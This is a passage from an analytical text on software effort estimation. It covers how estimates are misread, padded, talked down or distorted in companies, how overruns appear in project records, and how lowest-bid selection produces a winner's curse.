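An overrun can therefore occur when someone misreads a sound estimate. To see roughly how large such overruns could be, suppose that the 423 developers all estimated the 100-hour example task, and that each gave a correct figure for the kind of estimate they said they meant. Excluding developers whose meaning was unknown or fell under "other", the estimates would average 82 hours. Since the task takes 108 hours on average, the average effort would be about 33% above the average estimate.

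This is close to the usual overrun of about 30% for software projects, even though none of the estimates is biased. The match is partly luck, because the result depends on how uncertain the work is. If the standard deviation of the logarithm were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the figure would be 21%, and at 0.5 it would be 46%. The experiments also suggest that many "most likely" estimates are too low to be correct. So misreading could account for a good part of the overrun, but probably not all of it.

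Records of past projects can't settle the question unless they show what each estimate meant. If one estimator correctly gives 85 hours as the most likely effort and another wrongly gives 85 hours as the median, their overruns will be identical.

Grimstad and colleagues found this problem in a Norwegian software company. Over two years, they asked the people responsible for 32 projects to record the most likely effort. Only six clearly did. In 17 projects the figure was more like a plan or a price, usually with a risk buffer added, and the researchers couldn't classify the other nine. The six projects overran by 11% on average, while the 17 used 8% less effort than estimated. Once the researchers removed the buffers, typically 10–20%, the 17 projects also had an average overrun of about 10%. Without that adjustment, the second group would have seemed much better at estimating.

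So asking for the right kind of estimate isn't enough. The researchers found the mix of ideal and risk-averse estimates only because they had also asked people how they arrived at their figures.

In *A Critique of How We Measure and Interpret the Accuracy*, Jørgensen points out that a 30% overrun is likely to cause trouble if the estimate was the budget, but perhaps not if it was the most likely effort and the manager had added a large enough buffer. He seriously doubts the usefulness of surveys that don't specify what "estimate" means, and he thinks this problem may affect most surveys, including his own.

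Even a survey that defines its terms can be misread. In 2003, Moløkken-Østvold, Jørgensen and others studied software projects in Norway and found that government projects exceeded their most likely estimates of effort by significantly more than private ones did. Norway's largest morning newspaper reported on its front page that government IT projects overran by 6 billion kroner a year, and some members of parliament took this as evidence of wasted public money. But the researchers had compared actual effort with what the suppliers thought most likely, not with budgets. Budgets usually include a buffer, so the budget overruns were probably much smaller. The public debate was much more about whether to believe the figure than about how the government could become a better customer.

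## How five companies turned team estimates into promises

An estimate usually passes through several people before it reaches a client, and any of them can change it. Matsubara and colleagues saw this at Company A, a Brazilian firm with just over 100 employees that develops and maintains software for large telecom companies. Between January and March 2020, one of the researchers spent 38 half-days there, about 152 hours, and attended four estimation sessions and 40 daily meetings. The researchers then interviewed eight of the company's managers, team leaders and developers, and one person at each of four other companies, three in Brazil and one in Canada.

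### Three steps to a promise

The researcher attended the sessions of two teams, A1 and A2. Both had given up Planning Poker, a method in which team members estimate independently with numbered cards and then discuss their differences until they agree. The teams were young and inexperienced, and the discussions took too long.

People from backend development, frontend development and testing each gave an individual estimate. The group then agreed on an internal estimate, which the team promised to its leader. After the session, the leader turned this into a final figure and promised that to the customer. The two commitments for a task could therefore differ.

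When individual estimates differed, people explained their figures. The group might then take the average or the highest figure, or postpone the decision to another session. Sometimes an estimator switched to a more optimistic figure, either because colleagues strongly disagreed or because the leader doubted that the total was defensible.

### Nine days become eight

In one of Team A1's sessions, the leader counted nine days of work, with five for the backend and frontend in parallel and four for testing. The tester wanted two days for local testing and two for beta testing because the change might affect another system. The leader, still waiting for someone to confirm the frontend figure, wondered aloud whether nine days could be defended. The tester then offered to do each kind of testing in a day and a half, and the leader agreed to defend eight days.

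Nobody had mentioned anything new about the task, and the tester gave a reason for four days of testing but none for reducing it to three, so the change looks deliberate. It was small, about 11% of the total, and the study doesn't report how long the task took. Four days may have been too many, especially if the tester expected to bargain.

The parallel work also made testing the easiest place to cut. Shortening the backend work by a day would not have brought delivery forward unless the frontend developer also saved a day, but shortening testing by a day would have.

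### What made an estimate defensible

Team A1's leader told the researchers that developers could defend an estimate mostly by explaining it. The leader rejected estimates that seemed too padded, but accepted high ones if the developers could justify them. A task with many business rules, or one unlike anything the team had done before, could justify a high estimate.

The leader could also compare the estimates with a baseline estimate that a senior developer and the team manager supplied before each session. The baseline could be a useful check, but it could also act as an anchor. Nine days may have seemed too long only because the baseline was lower, though the study doesn't give the baseline for that task.

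In her doctoral dissertation, *From a Gambit to a Defense with SwEDeL*, Matsubara (2022) explains "not defensible" differently, as meaning that other stakeholders will not accept the figure. A well-explained estimate can still be unwelcome, and nobody asks a leader to defend a low one, so the check lowers high estimates without raising low ones. Suppose a team estimates three tasks at 8, 10 and 12 days, and each really needs 10. If the leader gets the 12 reduced to 10 and leaves the others alone, the average estimate falls from the correct 10 days to 9.3.

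Team A1's leader had a customer who tried to shorten every deadline, so the leader broke each estimate into items and went through them with the customer. According to the leader, this left the customer without arguments, and the customer was starting to accept the deadlines. But a list of items covers only the work that somebody can name in advance. Time for unforeseen problems is much harder to defend this way, even though these problems cause much of the long upper tail of possible effort.

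### "Around fifteen days"

The same leader said that a customer who heard "around fifteen days" would assume exactly 15. One of the company's managers had once given an approximate figure for a feature, and it had become a commitment. If 15 days was the team's median estimate, the company had an even chance of missing the deadline.

Customers in other companies may hear estimates in much the same way. For *Investigating Intentional Distortions in Software Cost Estimation*, Magazinius, Börjesson and Feldt (2011) interviewed 15 people at six large companies in Sweden. Two of them thought it should be obvious that a single figure isn't a promise, but acknowledged that people often treat first estimates as promises.

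Team A2's customer always complained that 10, 20 or 30 days was too much, because it suspected that someone had rounded the figure. So if a developer said 15 days, the team leader told the customer 17, which looked more exact but included two extra days.

### Who added the padding

Developers often padded their estimates before anyone else saw them. One developer at the Canadian company would say three days for a task they thought would take one, because they had been too optimistic in the past. They believed that every developer did something similar without talking about it.

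Some of what leaders regarded as padding may have been a sensible correction for optimism. If the developer has learned from experience that a "one-day" task usually takes longer, one day is close to an ideal estimate and three days may be an honest forecast.

Leaders also padded the team's internal estimate. Team A2's leader added one or two days to small tasks and up to five to large ones because the team was inexperienced, and added more if the estimator was known to be optimistic. If a developer who expects a task to take one day says three and the leader adds two, the customer hears five. A leader who suspects padding can also talk down an estimate that contains none.

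Team A1's leader rejected developers' estimates for having too much padding, then added some before talking to the customer. These actions can be consistent, because a leader who adds the padding knows how much there is and can decide what to use it for.

### No padding where the customer expected most

Some tasks got no padding, including urgent tasks, simple ones, those that managers understood well, and those that arrived with a deadline because the board of directors had already promised them. Leaders also found padding impossible when the customer had high expectations of a task. Team A2's leader said the team couldn't deliver such tasks late and ended up working overtime on them.

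This makes sense from the leader's position. A customer who cares about a feature will look closely at its deadline, and one with a technical background knows that it doesn't take a week to label a field. But the padding therefore depended on what the customer would accept, not on how uncertain the work was. Team A2's leader described a part of the system where a change could affect many other parts. Such changes need a reserve more than most work does, but the leader couldn't ask for one because the customer thought they were simple.

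In one of Team A2's sessions, a developer thought a task would take "at least one ideal day", and another estimated two days. A colleague said they always padded a little, but the leader said there was no room for it that week. The development estimate ended up at a day and a half, halfway between the two. It is hard to say what that figure meant, because the first developer had given a minimum under ideal conditions. The leader did openly raise the testing estimate from one day to one and a half, to cover other things that needed checking.

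### Why leaders hid it

Leaders usually didn't tell developers about the extra time they added to estimates. If the team estimated six days, Team A1's leader promised the customer a longer time without telling the team. One developer in Team A2 suspected that their leader did the same, but said that anyone who had estimated five days still had five days to finish.

This gave leaders more confidence that they could keep their promises, and it held developers to their own figures. Leaders also worried that people would work more slowly if they knew they had plenty of time. This worry has some basis. In Lorko and colleagues' grid experiment, people stretched out the work when their pay depended on hitting their own estimates.

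Secrecy has a drawback that the study doesn't discuss. A developer who is running late on day six may skip some testing, unaware that the customer doesn't expect the work until day eight. The software is then worse, even though the leader had two spare days that could have gone to testing.

### What the extra time was for

Some of the padding was a contingency reserve for problems with the task itself. Developers added it when they didn't know the code well or when a part of the system had caused trouble before. Leaders added it for large or poorly defined tasks, and for work that depended on other companies' software. One leader padded when a proposal was due before anyone had time to study whether a feature was feasible. This padding turns a median or most likely estimate into a more cautious one. That is normal project management, and a company could tell a reasonable customer about it.

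Teams also used padding on one task to finish another. Team A2's leader had promised a feature in 30 working days, counting on time from other tasks to complete it. An analyst at another company described contracts for four functions where the company delivered only three. It would build the fourth during a later project and pad that project's estimate to cover the work. If the price followed the estimate, the customer might pay for the function twice, but the study doesn't describe how these companies set their prices.

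The remaining reason was quality. Team A2 had delivered one feature before testing it, and the testers then found many bugs. The leader would add a day to some other task to fix such bugs. Programmers call this postponed work technical debt, because it lets a team deliver sooner but still has to be done later. Customers are often unwilling to pay for repairs with no visible benefit to them, so Matsubara and colleagues regard padding as one way for teams to get the time.

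The Swedish interviews support this part of the study. The most common reason Magazinius and colleagues found for deliberately raising an estimate was to hide other work in it. Six of the 15 people interviewed, from four of the six companies, mentioned this reason. One person had raised estimates for fixing bugs to make time for development, the opposite of what Team A2 did.

### Right in total, wrong for each task

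A team can pad the estimate for a later task to make up for pressure on an earlier one. Suppose tasks A and C each need 10 days of work. The customer will accept only six days for A, so the team delivers a basic version of A, promises C in 14 days, and uses four of those days to finish A.

| Task | Work it needs (days) | Promised (days) | Recorded (days) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 6 | 6 |
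| C | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The team keeps both promises, and the total of 20 days is correct. But if it records the hours under the task they were officially allotted to, the records will be wrong for both tasks. If the next project has three tasks like A and one like C, an estimator using these records will forecast 32 days for work that needs 40, and the team will use 25% more time than planned. (With one task like A and three like C, the forecast would be too high.) Checking the old estimates against the records wouldn't reveal the problem, because both estimates would show an error of zero. The customer also now believes that a task like A takes six days, and will probably expect the same next time.

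The damage to later estimates is an inference, because Matsubara and colleagues did not examine the companies' time records, but something similar happens in auditing. Mendoza (2018), in *Reducing Underreporting by Aggregating Budgeted Time*, writes that auditors at all levels commonly report fewer hours than they worked, which can lead to tight budgets. According to *Auditor Underreporting and Premature Sign-off*, later budgets may be unachievable, which could lead auditors to sign off work too early.

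Matsubara notes that higher managers sometimes remove hidden padding. If a manager who doesn't know about the arrangement cuts task C back to 10 days, the team has no time left to finish A.

So padding is a reasonable way to cope with a customer who won't accept realistic figures, but it also keeps the customer from learning that the figures were unrealistic. Matsubara and colleagues suggest that teams label their padding by purpose. If much of it covers other tasks or repairs, the team probably needs to improve its estimates or defend them better. The same researchers later developed a negotiation method for defending estimates, described in *The best defense is a good defense*. Labels would also improve the records, provided people logged their hours under the tasks they actually worked on.

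### How much one company can show

The study covers five companies, but the researchers observed only Company A, and many of the details come from two of its team leaders. The researchers spoke to one person at each of the other four companies, which is enough to show that padding also happens outside Company A but too little to describe how those companies work. All five used agile methods, in which teams plan and estimate small pieces of work every few weeks, so a firm that signs one large contract may behave differently.

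People may also be reluctant to admit that they change or pad their estimates. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by spending a long time with the teams and taking notes instead of recording anyone. They sent the notes to the interviewees for correction. Company A's teams later agreed that the results described their practice, and one manager wanted the findings on padding presented to a new team leader as training.

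The study is therefore good evidence that these things happen, and how. It can't show how often leaders talk estimates down, how many days of padding a typical promise contains, or whether the promises turned out to be too low.

### When the client approves the hours

A Dutch project provides the numbers that the Brazilian study lacks, although it worked differently. *Monitoring Effort Overruns in Software Maintenance* (Pluutus, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, analyses five years of records from a maintenance project at the IT consultancy Netcompany. When the client asked for a change to the system, the team estimated the hours, and the estimate became the authorized budget once the client approved it. A team that needed more hours had to list the remaining work and ask for approval again.

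The analysis covers 1,623 completed changes, which took about 33 hours on average. Of these, 53.4% took longer than the original estimate, 31.4% took less time, and 15.3% matched it exactly. Pluutus had to leave out about 31% of the project's change requests, mostly because they were unfinished or lacked an estimate or logged hours. The excluded requests may have been less well managed, so the true share of overruns could be higher.

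The team revised the estimate at least once for 44.9% of the changes, and about half of those had only one revision. Changes with many revisions ended up large but had often started with small estimates, which suggests that the work grew or turned out to be harder than expected.

Thanks to these revisions, only 34.9% of the changes ever exceeded the budget in force at the time. At least 18.5%, or about 300 changes, must therefore have started with too low an estimate and received a higher one before the hours ran out. The team still worked 7,602 hours beyond its approved budgets, 14.4% of all the hours it logged. (The thesis equates this with about 317 working days, which assumes that people work 24 hours a day. At eight hours a day it is about 950.)

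Many revisions came late. The team had already used up the old budget in 46.8% of cases, and only 28.3% of revisions came before it had used three-quarters. The team may have noticed problems too late, but a senior engineer and a team leader on the project also told Pluutus that the client could take weeks to approve more hours, and that the system recorded the new estimate only after approval. In the meantime, the team paused less important changes and continued urgent ones, using hours that nobody had authorized yet.

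The two practitioners also said that developers didn't track how much of a budget they had used, and usually saw what was left only when they logged their hours. Both explanations are probably true, but the records can't show how much each contributed. Pluutus suggests that teams review a task once they have used 75% of its budget. If this rule had been applied to the old records, about 56% of its warnings would have been correct, and they would have caught about 62% of the situations that led to an overrun. The practitioners liked the idea, but nobody had tried it on the project yet.

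Asking openly for more hours kept the client informed, but it meant preparing a detailed request and possibly waiting weeks. Leaders could avoid both by quietly adding two days to the estimate at the start, which may help explain why padding is so common.

Even these records may partly reflect the budgets. The recorded hours exactly matched the original estimate for about 250 changes, but came within a quarter of an hour of it for only about 20 others. The estimates were mostly in whole hours, while people often logged their time in quarter or half hours, so one would expect more near misses. Some of the exact matches could be small jobs that people logged in whole hours. But developers also said they sometimes rounded or adjusted their time, and some may have written down the hours the client had approved.

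## Estimates changed on purpose or to please

A lowered estimate doesn't show whether the estimator believes it. An estimator who hadn't noticed the client's influence would bet money on the lowered figure, while one who changed it to please the client would bet on a higher one.

Most participants in the seminar experiments denied that the customer's number had affected them, so they probably hadn't noticed its effect. The Brazilian tester who gave up a day of testing in front of the team leader evidently did so knowingly. A wish to please may lead an agreeable person to offer a low figure knowingly, or to read the specification more hopefully without noticing.

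### Developers who value harmony

In 2012, *Software Development Estimation Biases*, by Jørgensen and Grimstad, reported a study relevant to this wish. The researchers hired 374 developers, at normal hourly rates, from twelve outsourcing companies in India, Nepal, Vietnam, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. The developers estimated some tasks and then filled in a questionnaire about interdependence, the extent to which people define themselves through their relationships with others. They rated their agreement with statements such as "It is important for me to maintain harmony within my group." Psychologists had written the questionnaire for students, so the researchers changed "professor" to "boss" in an item about offering a seat on the bus.

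One task was to extend a football club's ticket system. Half of the developers read that the club wanted a "minor extension" and half that it wanted "new functionality", but both groups got the same list of requirements. Another task was to write a small program for taking photographs with a web camera. Some developers also read a long, irrelevant passage about the client, a dating company that held parties in smart restaurants. The researchers then compared the half of the developers who scored highest on interdependence with the other half.

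| What the developers read | Median estimate, high interdependence (work-hours) | Median estimate, low interdependence (work-hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket system, "minor extension" | 70 | 120 |
| Ticket system, "new functionality" | 100 | 120 |
| Photo program, short description | 50 | 80 |
| Photo program, with the dating company's story | 100 | 80 |

The wording and the story affected the estimates of developers with high scores (p ≤ 0.01 for both tasks), but the median estimates of the other developers didn't change.

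A wish to please could explain part of this. The word "minor" hints that the client hopes for a low estimate, and the developers who cared most about relationships responded to it. They also gave lower estimates for the photo program when nothing in the text hinted at a small job (p = 0.02), and for another task that the researchers had included for other reasons (p = 0.007). Jørgensen and Grimstad suggest that low estimates may seem more polite.

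But the dating company's story doubled the same developers' estimates, which would not please a client. Jørgensen and Grimstad offer two other explanations that fit this result better. People with high interdependence may search harder for indirect messages, and they may find it harder to ignore the context. Either tendency could lead a developer to find extra requirements in a story about parties, or to conclude from "minor" that the client would accept less testing. The researchers point out that all three explanations could be true at once, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

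In another task, developers first said whether they had written more or less than a given number of lines of code per hour in their last project, either 1 or 200, and then estimated the actual figure. The median estimates were 15 lines after the low number and 100 after the high one, and interdependence made practically no difference. So a number can strongly affect people's estimates whether or not they care much about harmony. This supports the view that the seminar results don't depend on a wish to please, although the number here was about the developers' own past work. None of the tasks included a client's budget or deadline, where a wish to please would have had the most influence.

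In a short commentary, *Software development estimation biases*, Aranda (2012) asks whether these biases are purely cognitive or come from a desire to please and connect with others, and thinks the study helps to answer this. It helps a little, but there are reasons for caution. The researchers ran more than 100 statistical tests, so some of their significant results will be due to chance. They tested the two halves of the sample separately instead of testing whether the effect differed between them. The Indian developers had the highest interdependence scores, but also the least experience (20 months on average, against 39 for the whole sample) and generally the lowest estimates. Some of the link between harmony and low estimates could therefore come from inexperience or from how particular companies work. The Ukrainian developers, who had the lowest interdependence scores, reacted most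 strongly to the dating company's story; their median estimate was 60 hours without it and 200 with it.

The developers also had little to gain from pleasing anyone, since they worked anonymously, had no client waiting for the figures, and got the same pay whatever they wrote. If a wish to please still lowered their estimates, they were probably acting more from habit than calculation. The experiment can't show how the same people would behave with a contract or a promotion at stake.

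### Why people say they change estimates

Researchers have mostly had to study deliberate changes by asking people about them. Magazinius and colleagues call an estimate distorted if it is no longer the most likely forecast given the information available, and the distortion intentional if someone changed the estimate to achieve something else. Raising an estimate because the client has added a feature doesn't count as distortion. They asked interviewees at six large Swedish companies to describe how a recent project was estimated and what everyone involved wanted. They left any direct question about other changes until the end, because people are reluctant to discuss office politics.

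Thirteen of the 15 interviewees described some distortion of estimates. Eleven had seen it raise estimates and ten had seen it lower them. The table shows the main reasons for deliberate distortion.

| Reason | Effect on the estimate | Interviewees who mentioned it | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure from management | Lower | 7 | 4 |
| Selling a project or feature | Lower | 6 | 3 |
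| Hiding other work | Higher | 6 | 4 |
| Avoiding an overspend | Higher | 4 | 3 |
| Protecting jobs | Higher | 4 | 3 |
| Getting rid of an unwanted feature | Higher | 3 | 3 |
| Preparing for a negotiation | Either | 6 | 6 |
| Using the budget as the estimate | Either | 3 | 3 |

Management sometimes pressed for lower estimates indirectly. One interviewee explained that managers expect the cost to fall when they remove a feature, even if the feature was a by-product of others and removing it saves almost nothing. Suppose a team estimates 100 hours for five features, and management drops one and expects the rest to take 80. If the remaining four share most of their code with the fifth, they might still take 95 hours, and an agreed estimate of 80 would be 15 hours too low.

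Some people lower an estimate to sell a project, even though nobody is pressing them to. Interviewees said that when a project runs out of money, the company almost always finds more. A project manager who knows this has little reason to state the full cost at the start, when doing so might prevent approval.

Negotiation can push estimates up and down at once. Developers who expect product planners to cut their estimates raise them first. A developer who believes a task will take 100 hours and expects a cut of a fifth asks for 125. The planner cuts this to 100, which suits them both. But a new colleague who honestly asks for 100 will get 80, and will learn to ask for 125 next time. The planner then can't tell honest estimates from padded ones, and has good reason to keep cutting.

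Some experienced managers asked what the budget was and gave that figure as their estimate. This looks different from anchoring, because people in the experiments typically moved only part of the way towards the customer's number.

### Who is telling the story

Thirteen of the 15 interviewees were project or line managers, only one of whom also belonged to higher management, and one interviewee was a developer. The accounts of pressure from above therefore came mostly from people subject to it. A senior manager might have described the same conversations as removing padding, and might sometimes have been right. The interviewees also talked mainly about other people's behaviour, and they could not easily tell whether a colleague's low estimate was deliberate or a sincere mistake.

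Still, they didn't only blame their superiors. Project managers said that project managers understate costs to get projects started and ask for more people than they need. These remarks don't seem to flatter their own profession. The counts are less informative than the descriptions, because seven of the interviewees came from one company and three companies supplied only one each, so seven mentions of management pressure don't show that managers push down half of all estimates.

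Magazinius and Feldt (2011), in *Confirming Distortional Behaviors in Software Cost Estimation Practice*, tried to find out how common these things are. They collected 48 questionnaires from eight companies. Respondents rated how often they had seen evidence of each behaviour, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The averages include:

- overlooked tasks and risks: 3.5
- raising estimates so as not to overspend: 3.2
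- ordering estimates that are too low: 3.0
- raising or lowering estimates before a negotiation: 2.8
- lowering estimates to sell an idea: 2.5
- basing estimates on the budget: 2.5
- raising estimates to protect jobs: 1.7

A score of 3 means "sometimes". According to these answers, managers sometimes order estimates that are too low, but teams forget tasks at least as often, and people raise estimates for safety about as often as managers push them down. An average overrun could result from any mixture of these factors.

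The survey's sample is weak. Twenty-nine of the answers came from one contractor, where only 17% of the people on the mailing list replied, and people with a grievance about estimates may have been more likely to reply. Another 13 came from a seminar for employees of two companies that had already taken part in the interviews, so they don't provide an independent check. The survey also gives little evidence about whether agile methods help, because 29 of the 30 "agile" answers came from the contractor.

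The same article contains three managers' accounts of their own companies. The most revealing is from a project manager at the contractor, who said customers would challenge the firm to develop a product for less. The firm knew this and raised its first estimates, but the bargaining often still produced a figure that was too low. When the customer asked at the end why the project had cost so much, the answer was, "Otherwise it would not have been accepted." In the records, the project would look like any other overrun. The account is more credible than a complaint about someone else because the manager is describing the firm's own conduct in an unflattering way.

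At a company that made business software, the incentives favoured high estimates instead. Overspending could seriously damage a career, while underspending was easier to forgive. Project managers added a margin to what they thought most likely, and if the margin turned out too large, the team spent it on refinements. A line manager at a third company, which made mechanical products with software in them, saw nothing sinister in low estimates for favourite projects, because people with a good idea are "passionate about it". That may be true of many cases that colleagues would describe as selling, since someone who badly wants a project to go ahead can easily come to believe that it will be cheap.

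### Older surveys of management pressure

The American researchers Albert Lederer and Jayesh Prasad studied these motives two decades earlier. According to Magazinius and colleagues, Lederer and others first interviewed 17 information systems managers and staff and four managers from user departments. The interviewees wanted to help the company succeed and advance their own careers. They could do this by completing many projects, for which low estimates were useful because they got projects approved, or by completing projects within their estimates, for which high estimates were safer.

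A survey with 116 responses then linked these preferences to behaviour. People who cared more about completing a large number of projects were more likely to shrink estimates. Shrinking was most common among planners who estimated the work, and padding was most common among developers who would later do the work themselves. This makes sense, because a planner benefits when a project is approved, while the developer has to meet the estimate.

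In a later analysis of the same answers, Lederer and Prasad sorted 24 possible causes of inaccurate estimates into four groups, based on how respondents' ratings of them correlated. One group was political and included management pressure to raise or reduce estimates, cutting a project's scope to keep it within its estimate, and managers removing padding. So respondents who reported one kind of political interference tended to report the others too. The analysis doesn't measure how much any of them added to an overrun.

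In survey results published by Lederer and Prasad (1993), respondents said that only one in four projects finished within its estimate, and the main cause they gave was users changing their requirements, not management. Here too, respondents named a cause outside their own office. Magazinius and Feldt observe that most of the causes people give in such surveys are beyond their control and not of their making. Few estimators could have reported being too optimistic or anchoring on a budget if they had done so unknowingly.

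The 1993 results also link more accurate estimating to performance reviews that consider whether people met their estimates. This doesn't prove that accountability makes people forecast better, because people can also meet their estimates by padding them and working more slowly, as in Lorko's grid experiment. The business software company, with its margins and refinements, seems to have worked in much the same way.

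Some researchers treat deliberate deception as the main explanation for low estimates. Magazinius and Feldt cite a 2002 study of public works by Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, who argued that forecasting techniques had improved over the years but cost forecasts had not become more accurate. If honest technical error were the cause, the errors should have shrunk. This is a good argument against purely technical explanations but a weaker one against unnoticed influence, because people who don't know that a budget affects them have no reason to correct for it, even with better techniques.

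### What Landmark's project records can show

Project records have an advantage over interviews because nobody has to admit to changing an estimate. A well-known set comes from Landmark Graphics, a software company in Houston. Todd Little, who worked there, compared its project estimates with what happened. The estimates came from project managers' status reports, according to *The Cone of Uncertainty*, a book chapter on the debate that followed. Little describes the software as "for market" in the summary of a talk, so managers would more often have had a planned release date in mind than a single client's deadline.

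Little wanted to test the "cone of uncertainty", the idea that estimates become steadily more accurate as a project goes on. Barry Boehm drew the cone in his 1981 book on software economics, and McConnell made it popular. At the start of the cone, estimates may be four times too high or too low. Boehm wrote in a footnote in the book that he had set the ranges "subjectively", but many people took the cone for a summary of data.

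Little (2006), in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, found that the range of uncertainty at Landmark stayed nearly the same throughout a project. This could be because managers kept reporting a date they had been given, whatever the team had learned, or because the team estimated honestly and the last part of each project was as unpredictable as the first.

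A later analysis of the same data, The Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021), shows that part of any narrowing is simple arithmetic. An estimate of total time can't be less than the time already spent, so

actual time / estimated time ≤ 1 / share of the project completed

Suppose a project will take 20 months in the end. After 10 months the estimate must be at least 10, so the actual time can be at most twice the estimate. After 16 months it can be at most 1.25 times the estimate. A manager who learned nothing and always announced that the work would be finished today would still become more accurate every month. (It follows that Little's constant range can't describe total duration right up to the end of a project. It could describe the time remaining.)

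No similar limit applies to estimates that are too high. The Shape of Code argues that managers have other reasons to treat the two kinds of error differently. News of a delay makes a manager look bad, so managers are tempted to postpone a new estimate for as long as possible. A manager with time to spare has a reason to keep the extra time, since something may still go wrong.

By month 6 of a project planned for 12 months, a manager might privately expect it to take 18 but keep reporting 12 until month 11. Another manager who really believed in 12 months until month 11 would file identical status reports.

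At Landmark, managers reported weekly, and each project's core team updated its estimate whenever it reached a consensus. A group would find it harder to maintain a false figure than one manager would, but everyone in the group may have known which date the company wanted. The data contain 882 estimates for 121 projects, or about seven per project. As The Shape of Code points out, they don't show whether a new estimate took account of what the team had learned, added a percentage to the old one, or was a figure that the people paying for the project would accept. They also leave out cancelled projects, which may have included some of the worst estimates.

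The records alone can't show that Landmark's figures were targets. Even if most projects took longer than estimated, the managers might have been honestly reporting the most likely duration, which projects usually exceed. Optimism that nobody noticed would also produce the same pattern.

Eveleens and Verhoef, who also analysed Landmark's data, argue more broadly that the direction of an organisation's forecast errors reflects what it uses its forecasts for. This agrees well with the interviews. Companies with equally good estimators will tend to get low estimates if they pick projects by estimated cost, and high ones if they punish overspending. Lederer and Prasad (1998) similarly proposed, in *A Causal Model for Software Cost Estimating Error*, that the use of an estimate influences how people produce it and therefore how accurate it is.

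The argument explains a pattern across a whole organisation without assuming that anyone lies. Planners may pass over cautious estimators, or developers may gradually learn which figures cause disputes and stop thinking of them. The argument also implies that estimation errors are a doubtful measure of ability, a point that *Analyzing and interpreting software development cost estimation error* (2025) raises about software developers in general. If an estimator privately expected 120 man-months but wrote 90 because a manager insisted, and the project took 120, the records will show the estimator as wrong by a third.

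## How choosing the lowest bid favours low estimates

A client who takes the cheapest offer can get a commitment that is too low even if every bidder estimated honestly and none of them knew the budget. *Overoptimistic Predictions*, a chapter of Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's book, quotes a software company manager who complained, "We only win contracts when we have been overoptimistic." When the company knew a kind of work well and estimated it realistically, its price was higher and it was less likely to win.

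### The winner's curse with up to ten bidders

Suppose a project would take any firm 120 man-months, but no firm knows this. Each firm's estimate is equally likely to be 80, 100, 120, 140 or 160 man-months, so the estimates are right on average, and no firm's estimate depends on another's. Every firm turns its estimate into a price in the same way, and the client accepts the lowest price.

With two bidders, there are 25 equally likely pairs of estimates. The lower of the two is 80 in nine pairs, 100 in seven, 120 in five, 140 in three and 160 in one. The average winning estimate is therefore 104, and over many such projects the work takes 15% more effort than the winners estimated. With more bidders, the overrun grows:

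| Bidders | Average winning estimate (man-months) | Chance that the winner estimated too low | Overrun across many projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 120 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 104 | 64% | 15% |
| 3 | 96 | 78% | 25% |
| 5 | 88 | 92% | 36% |
| 10 | 82 | 99% | 46% |

A firm with several rivals will usually lose the bid when it estimates 140 or 160, so most of the projects it completes will overrun, even though none of these firms is biased.

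A profit margin may not cover the winner's underestimate. If every firm adds 25% to its estimated cost, the winner breaks even on average against two rivals, since 96 × 1.25 = 120. Against four rivals, it charges for 110 man-months and does 120. Jørgensen describes a simulation with a similar result in *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates*. Five competent bidders each expected a 25% profit, but the winner made a substantial loss in several realistic scenarios.

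The overrun also depends on the size of the errors. If the estimates ranged only from 100 to 140, in steps of 10, the overrun with five bidders would be 15% instead of 36%.

Economists usually advise firms to bid more cautiously when they have many competitors, but the bidding managers Jørgensen talked to tended to bid as usual or more aggressively, because they saw little chance of winning otherwise. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suggest that adding about 15% to the estimate may make sense in some typical software projects with five to ten bidders. In the example, five bidders would have to add 36% to break even, because all the variation between their estimates is error. A firm that adds this much while its rivals add nothing will rarely win.

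### When a low estimate is deserved

In reality, some firms work faster than others, so a low estimate may be partly justified. Jørgensen, in *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers*, gives a formula that allows for this:

expected overrun = (1 − r × s) × (1 − w)

Here r is the correlation between estimated and actual effort, s is the standard deviation of actual effort divided by that of estimated effort, and w is the winning estimate divided by the average estimate. The formula assumes that the bidders are right on average and that estimated and actual effort are both normally distributed.

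When a firm's estimate is below average, r × s is the fraction of the difference that reflects less work. If a firm estimates 50 hours less than average and r × s is 0.3, it will probably need 15 hours less than average. In the example above, r × s is zero because every firm needs 120 man-months. If r × s were 1, choosing the lowest estimate would cause no overrun.

In Jørgensen's example, r = 0.6, s = 0.5 and w = 0.5, so the overrun is 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of the average effort. It is larger as a percentage of the winner's estimate. If the average is 100 hours, the winner estimates 50 and needs 85, which is 70% more than its estimate.

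Jørgensen reports testing the formula on one real dataset, where it predicted overruns quite accurately. In an experiment for *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects* (2013), he also had software professionals estimate a set of tasks and then complete them. According to his slides, *How to avoid disappointments in software projects (and life)*, 20 developers did the same five tasks, and lower estimates carried a higher risk of overrun. This evidence is unusually good because it includes results from developers a client would have rejected. Jørgensen concluded that selection can explain much of the overrun in software projects.

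But the lowest bidder is sometimes the best. In September 2012, Jørgensen asked for bids on a small database system at vWorker, an online marketplace where clients hired programmers and small software firms. He received 16 proposals, priced from $99 to $15,660. He hired six providers who looked equally competent and had each build the whole system, as he describes in *Better Selection of Software Providers Through Trialsourcing*.

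| Provider | Price | Estimated hours | Actual hours | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $412 | 43 | 29 | −33% |
| B | $799 | 65 | 84 | +29% |
| C | $1,250 | 136 | 187 | +38% |
| D | $2,177 | 340 | 242 | −29% |
| E | $5,177 | 180 | 527 | +193% |
| F | $5,684 | 334 | 474 | +42% |

Provider A was the cheapest, used the least effort, made the fewest errors and wrote the most readable code. Fitting a straight line to the six results gives an r × s of about 1, so the low estimates in this group were fully justified, though six providers are too few to measure this reliably. Jørgensen admits that, as a cautious client, he would probably have turned down a bid so far below the others.

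### Why the cheapest firm may be less skilled

A client knows each bidder's price but can only guess how skilled the bidder is, since bidders describe their own competence and choose their own references. Clients therefore tend to give too much weight to price, and skilled firms with higher prices lose contracts they should have won. Economists call this adverse selection. Unlike the winner's curse, it could leave the client with a poor supplier even if every firm estimated its own time perfectly.

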